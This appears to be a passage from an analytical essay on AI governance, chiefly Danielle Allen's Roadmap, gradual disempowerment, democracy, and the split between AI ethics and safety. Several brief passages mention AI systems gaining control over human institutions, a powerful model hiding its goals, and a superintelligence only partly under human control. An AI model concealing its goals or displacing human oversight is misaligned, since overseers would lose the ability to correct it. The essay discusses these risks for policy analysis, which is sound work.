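In Allen's Paris case, a few people still hold the power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how even those few could lose it. AI systems would replace people bit by bit in the economy, culture and government, until humans had little influence over any of them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or any hostile machine, and that it could end in an existential catastrophe.

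A company's managers might let an AI system set prices, and later hire staff and choose investments, because their competitors do. Each decision would be sensible, but eventually the managers could not overrule the system without ruining the company. If this happened throughout the economy, the executives of AI companies would be as powerless as everyone else.

The contrast with Allen's position is only partial, since Allen and Weyl count rule by a self-aware machine as one form of singularity. They see little difference for self-government between rule by a machine and rule by a small, uniform elite. But the remedies differ. Breaking up the largest AI companies would spread power among more people, but it could speed up gradual disempowerment, because stronger competition gives each company more reason to hand its decisions to AI.

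*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption is questionable, because people who see their jobs and influence disappearing may vote for restrictions while their votes still count. Allen's argument depends less on it, since the private power that worries her already exists.

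### Good results and survival

People who value democracy only for its results would see no harm in losing the vote if a company-controlled AI system delivered better health and less crime than any parliament. Allen faced a version of this view in May 2025, when she debated Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants a monarchy to replace the US government. According to Harvard Magazine's *Danielle Allen Debates Far-Right Blogger Curtis Yarvin* (2025), she recalled ancestors who had fought for the rights of women and Black Americans, and who believed that empowerment was the foundation of a good life. She also argued from results, saying that autocracies have not "delivered good for human beings".

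The record of human autocrats does not settle how well a machine would govern. A more general reply is that people who cannot remove a ruler depend on its continued goodwill, and whoever builds the machine decides what counts as a good result. But this is also an argument about results. A thought experiment can test whether democracy has value of its own. Two countries have identical laws, incomes and life expectancy, but citizens made the laws in the first and a company imposed them in the second. Anyone who would regret moving from the first country to the second values something besides results.

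Many people probably would regret it, which supports Allen's view. But their regret does not show how much health or wealth a share in government is worth. Power-sharing liberalism gives positive and negative liberties equal weight, but the Roadmap does not say how to weigh either against lives.

Extinction is the most extreme form of that problem because it would end democracy permanently, whereas countries such as Spain and Chile recovered democracy after dictatorship. If extinction and the loss of democracy were equally likely, extinction would be worse even on Allen's theory, because nobody would be left to govern themselves. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio treats the two dangers together. The summary of his essay in Journal of Democracy's *Safeguarding Democracy for the AI Era* calls for action to protect "democracy, human rights, and our very existence".

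Allen can accept that extinction is worse and still treat the loss of democracy as a serious harm. She thinks private power is already concentrated, while the chance of extinction is uncertain. The loss of democracy might also become harder to reverse, because past dictators needed soldiers and workers, who could refuse to obey, but a regime with capable machines would need far fewer of them.

Who may expose everyone to the risk of extinction is also a democratic question. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow companies to pursue artificial general intelligence at all. A company that risks people's lives without their consent wrongs them even if no disaster follows. A public with real power could stop the company, or it might accept the risk for the sake of better medicine or out of fear that a rival country would build it first.

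## Whether present harms and extreme risks compete

A public that decided to guard against extinction would still have to deal with fraud, biased software and lost jobs. In the Roadmap, Allen and colleagues reject the assumption, which underlies much of the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety, that a government must choose which of these to address. They call the choice between present harms and future risks "a false dichotomy" and the supposed trade-off "an organizational problem". They think a government can resolve it by giving the right tasks to the right public bodies, without first settling a philosophical dispute.

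### How the Roadmap divides the work

The Roadmap's argument is only a few sentences long and appears to have three steps. First, present harms and extreme risks call for different skills. An official who investigates unfair hiring software needs to know employment law, while someone who tests an unreleased model for hacking ability needs to know computer security. Second, different public bodies can have these skills and work at the same time. Third, a government can therefore pursue both aims.

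Under this plan, existing agencies would handle near-term harms, because laws on consumer protection, labour, health and discrimination already cover many of them. Each agency would have its own technical office, which could also do some ethics research. A new regulator would track emergent capabilities, the unexpected abilities that appear as models become more powerful, and would help the agencies agree on concepts and standards. Allen and colleagues want both the agencies and the new regulator to pursue public benefits as well, because they think most AI policy focuses too much on risk. They divide the programme into six tasks.

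| Task | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Block and mitigate harm | Existing agencies enforce the law, and an industry-backed board certifies low-risk tools |
| See and master emergent capabilities | The new regulator oversees leading laboratories with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security |
| Block bad actors | Security testing, ways to authenticate content, and shared information between countries |
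| Steer towards public goods | Public research money for uses such as teaching, translation and drug development |
| Build human capital | An expectation of national service for technical graduates, and ethics training in government AI teams |
| Invest in democratic steering capacity | Ranked-choice voting, non-partisan primaries, civic education and online consultation |

It is unclear how independent the new regulator would be. Allen and colleagues call for a free-standing body, but for the United States they give the role to the Department of Commerce, which also promotes American business. A department with both jobs might be slow to block a profitable product.

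### Money, staff and attention

The first step of the argument overstates the difference in skills. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from. Scott Alexander's 2021 Astral Codex Ten post, *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, gives another example. Research into how models reach their decisions could help explain a parole algorithm today and later reveal whether a more powerful system is hiding its goals.

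If the same specialists can do both kinds of work, separate agencies will compete to hire them and may fail to share what they learn. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. The Roadmap's coordinating regulator would partly meet this objection, especially if it kept a pool of technical staff whom the other agencies could borrow. Each agency could then keep its own legal powers without building its own laboratory.

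The second step depends on someone funding all these bodies. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, commented on Allen's presentation of the Roadmap at a research workshop (Ash Center, *GETTING-Plurality — "A Roadmap for Governing AI"*). He also worked at the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, from April 2024 to January 2025. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk about that job, Reich (2025) recalled that Congress never authorized or funded the institute. He said it ran on "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget, and Stanford lent him to the government at no cost. He remembered 20 to 25 people at a staff retreat. A team of that size could not examine everything, and it mostly tested models for a narrow set of national-security dangers.

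Allen could reply that budgets can grow. The Roadmap asks for large public investments, and its human-capital task is meant to increase the supply of specialists. This would ease the shortage but would not remove the need to rank. A government that funds both a fire brigade and flood defences still decides every year how much to spend on each, and a government with two AI agencies, one for each kind of harm, would have to do the same.

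Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that some ranking is necessary. They would rank projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent, and they suspect that work on catastrophes would not rank first. But to apply this rule, a funder has to estimate how likely the catastrophes are, and the two communities disagree about that.

In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2024), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas trace disputes about urgency and money to this disagreement, but they also find a difference in values. AI safety researchers tend to focus on the interests of the greatest number of people, including future generations, while AI ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Because of this difference, two officials who agreed on every probability could still divide a budget differently. The Roadmap therefore goes too far in denying that the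 problem is philosophical.

Even so, Bristow and colleagues recommend the Roadmap as a model for handling differences over priorities. They reject the idea of two opposed camps, partly because many people's views fit neither and partly because both communities support many of the same policies. Their recommendation makes most sense if the Roadmap's claim is the practical one that a government can act before the experts agree. An elected legislature could divide the money and revise the shares as evidence arrives. This fits Allen's political theory, because the public's representatives would rank the priorities. But voters may neglect small minorities harmed by biased software, and future generations have no vote.

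Political attention may be less scarce than money. Bristow and colleagues cite a December 2023 essay by Erich Grunewald, who concluded that attention to existential risk had probably not distracted people from current harms. But all kinds of interest in AI were growing that year. Competition for attention could be stronger when a legislature has time for only one AI bill.

Alexander also thinks the two concerns are "naturally aligned". He was responding to a Washington Post article by the economist Daron Acemoglu, one of Allen's co-authors on *How AI Fails Us*. Acemoglu had listed the damage AI was already doing and urged readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Alexander compared this to arguing that climate change cannot cause famine in 2100 because it is causing wildfires now. Alexander is right that a present harm is not evidence against a future one. The Roadmap avoids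 Acemoglu's mistake by asking governments to prepare for both.

Alexander nevertheless argues on Astral Codex Ten that while most technologies make it easier for people to do harm, a superintelligent machine would be a new sort of actor, whose ethics people could only partly control. He therefore defends the right of some people to work on that danger separately. His argument supports the Roadmap's division of labour better than it supports the merger that Harding and Kirk-Giannini want.

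### When protection concentrates power

A larger budget does not help when a measure against one harm makes another harm worse. Licensing is the clearest case. If meeting the conditions of a licence cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2% of it on the licence, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. The rule might protect the public from a dangerous model while also shielding the large company from competition. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that talk of existential risk benefits big companies by encouraging this sort of red tape.

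Allen replies that most of the laboratories that would need a licence already need enormous sums of money. Makers of low-risk tools would classify their own products and could seek certification from the industry-backed board, whose catalogue the regulator would audit. Allen and colleagues also want governments to use competition law, and they suggest putting members of the public on the boards of AI companies or consulting citizens' assemblies. A regulator could make such arrangements a condition of the licence, so that any company that stayed dominant would at least have to answer to the public.

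These replies reduce the conflict but do not end it. Companies that answer to the public are better than companies that do not, but *How AI Fails Us* called for many centres of development, and a few large companies would not provide them, even if they were accountable. Public computing power could help smaller competitors, but the Roadmap proposes it mainly so that the government can test models. It would spread power only if universities and small companies could use it too.

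Limits on open release raise a similar problem. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that the subject is heavily debated and cite a joint statement from Mozilla that openness improves safety. Their proposed global accord would rule out only "unregulated" release, so Allen could say that a regulator might test a model and then approve its release, or hold it back until software companies had repaired the flaws it could exploit. A delay of a few months would do little to entrench the leading companies, but a regulator that took extreme risks seriously might want a permanent ban on open release of the most capable models, which would entrench those companies a great deal.

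In such a case a competition authority could favour release while a security agency opposed it, and both would be doing their jobs properly. The Roadmap provides a body to coordinate them but no principle for deciding which should prevail. A minister or a legislature would still have to judge how much concentration of power to accept for a given gain in security.

### Europe, Britain and the United States

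Allen and colleagues criticised a draft of the European Union's AI Act, as the final text had not yet been published. The draft regulated uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, and left the underlying models largely alone. They objected that it overlooked harms from building AI, including harsh working conditions and damage to the climate. They also wanted bans on more of the dangerous uses, and a strategy for new harms from more powerful systems.

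The final law, which the EU adopted in 2024, supplies much of that strategy. It keeps the rules for particular uses and adds duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". By default, this includes any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most uses. This division of work is close to the Roadmap's, although the EU does not require a licence.

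The Act shows that a legislature can cover both kinds of harm in one law. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but that November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, due to start in August 2026, by up to 16 months. The proposal had more to do with late technical standards than with a judgment about which harms matter more. Still, a postponement would mean a longer wait for protection for people whom existing systems treat unfairly.

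Britain is a harder test, because its government narrowed the remit of a body that had covered both present harms and extreme risks. When the AI Safety Institute began in 2023, its subjects ranged from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* listed societal impacts as one of the institute's four areas of risk and noted that the institute was not a regulator. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

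Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, explained the change in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department dealt with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports efforts to develop remedies for discrimination. The institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and dangers from the models themselves. His reasoning closely resembles the Roadmap's, since he treats the narrowing as a division of labour, not a judgement that bias is unimportant.

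A division of labour works only if each side has the means to do its share. The government had opened the Fairness Innovation Challenge with up to £400,000, compared with £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute. These sums leave out the work on bias by Britain's equality and data-protection regulators. But supporting new remedies is different from testing the most advanced models before their release, which the institute was set up to do. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported the worries of Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society.

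People close to the institute played down the change. Kyle insisted that its work "won't change", and Fortune (2025) quoted its chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that its focus had been on security from the start. His claim is hard to reconcile with the launch announcement, which mentioned bias. Reich, in America, thought the difference was mostly branding. The institute still studies how AI could influence people's views and how society can become more resilient, so it has not dropped social questions altogether. But it is now part of the Cabinet Office, and a single department may no longer oversee both kinds of work.

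The Roadmap lost much of its basis when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order. Allen and colleagues had built on the order's councils for coordinating agencies and on the role it gave the Department of Energy in testing models. Laws against discrimination and consumer fraud stayed in force because Congress had passed them, unlike the newer arrangements for advanced models. This is a point in favour of relying on existing agencies.

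The US AI Safety Institute survived, although the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Three months earlier, Reich had called its narrow focus on national security helpful, since the new administration also had reason to fear biological weapons and cyberattacks. Companies voluntarily let the institute test their models. He thought the testing was in their interest because they could say that they weren't the ones evaluating their own models.

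In both countries, security testing survived a change in political priorities better than work on bias did. This resembles the competition that AI ethics researchers had feared, but it is not clear that fear of extinction caused it. Reich had the impression that safety advocates had won over national-security officials by dropping talk of extinction and demonstrating how AI might help someone make a biological weapon.

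### What the language of safety leaves out

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would end the division by redefining AI safety as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Bias and invasions of privacy would then belong to the field as fully as catastrophes do. But they concede that questions about power and legitimacy are "not naturally posed in the language of harm reduction". Measuring whether a dominant AI company raises prices or spreads falsehoods doesn't settle whether it is entitled to so much power over other people, which is the question that matters most to Allen. A government could therefore unite the two communities around harm and still leave that question out.

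Brian J. Chen, policy director at the research institute Data & Society, fears that this will happen in practice. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, responded to a speech in which Vice President Kamala Harris defined AI safety broadly enough to satisfy both communities. He thought this was clever politics but would leave critics of the industry worse off. He cites the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, who argues that President Truman's promise to protect Black Americans from "lawless violence" made lawful violence by the state look more legitimate, and that reformers ended up modernising the police. Chen expects something similar in AI, where officials may audit a surveillance system for bias without asking whether anyone should collect the data.

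The analogy shows how audits could weaken deeper criticism, but it does not establish that they do. An audit can also give campaigners the evidence they need to get a system banned. Chen's objection applies less to the Roadmap than to Harris's speech, because the Roadmap calls for competition law, more power for workers and electoral reform alongside testing. But it sets out the rules for laboratories in more detail and offers its democratic reforms only as examples. A government could carry out the first three tasks and ignore the sixth, acting against both biased software and extreme risks while leaving the companies as powerful as before.
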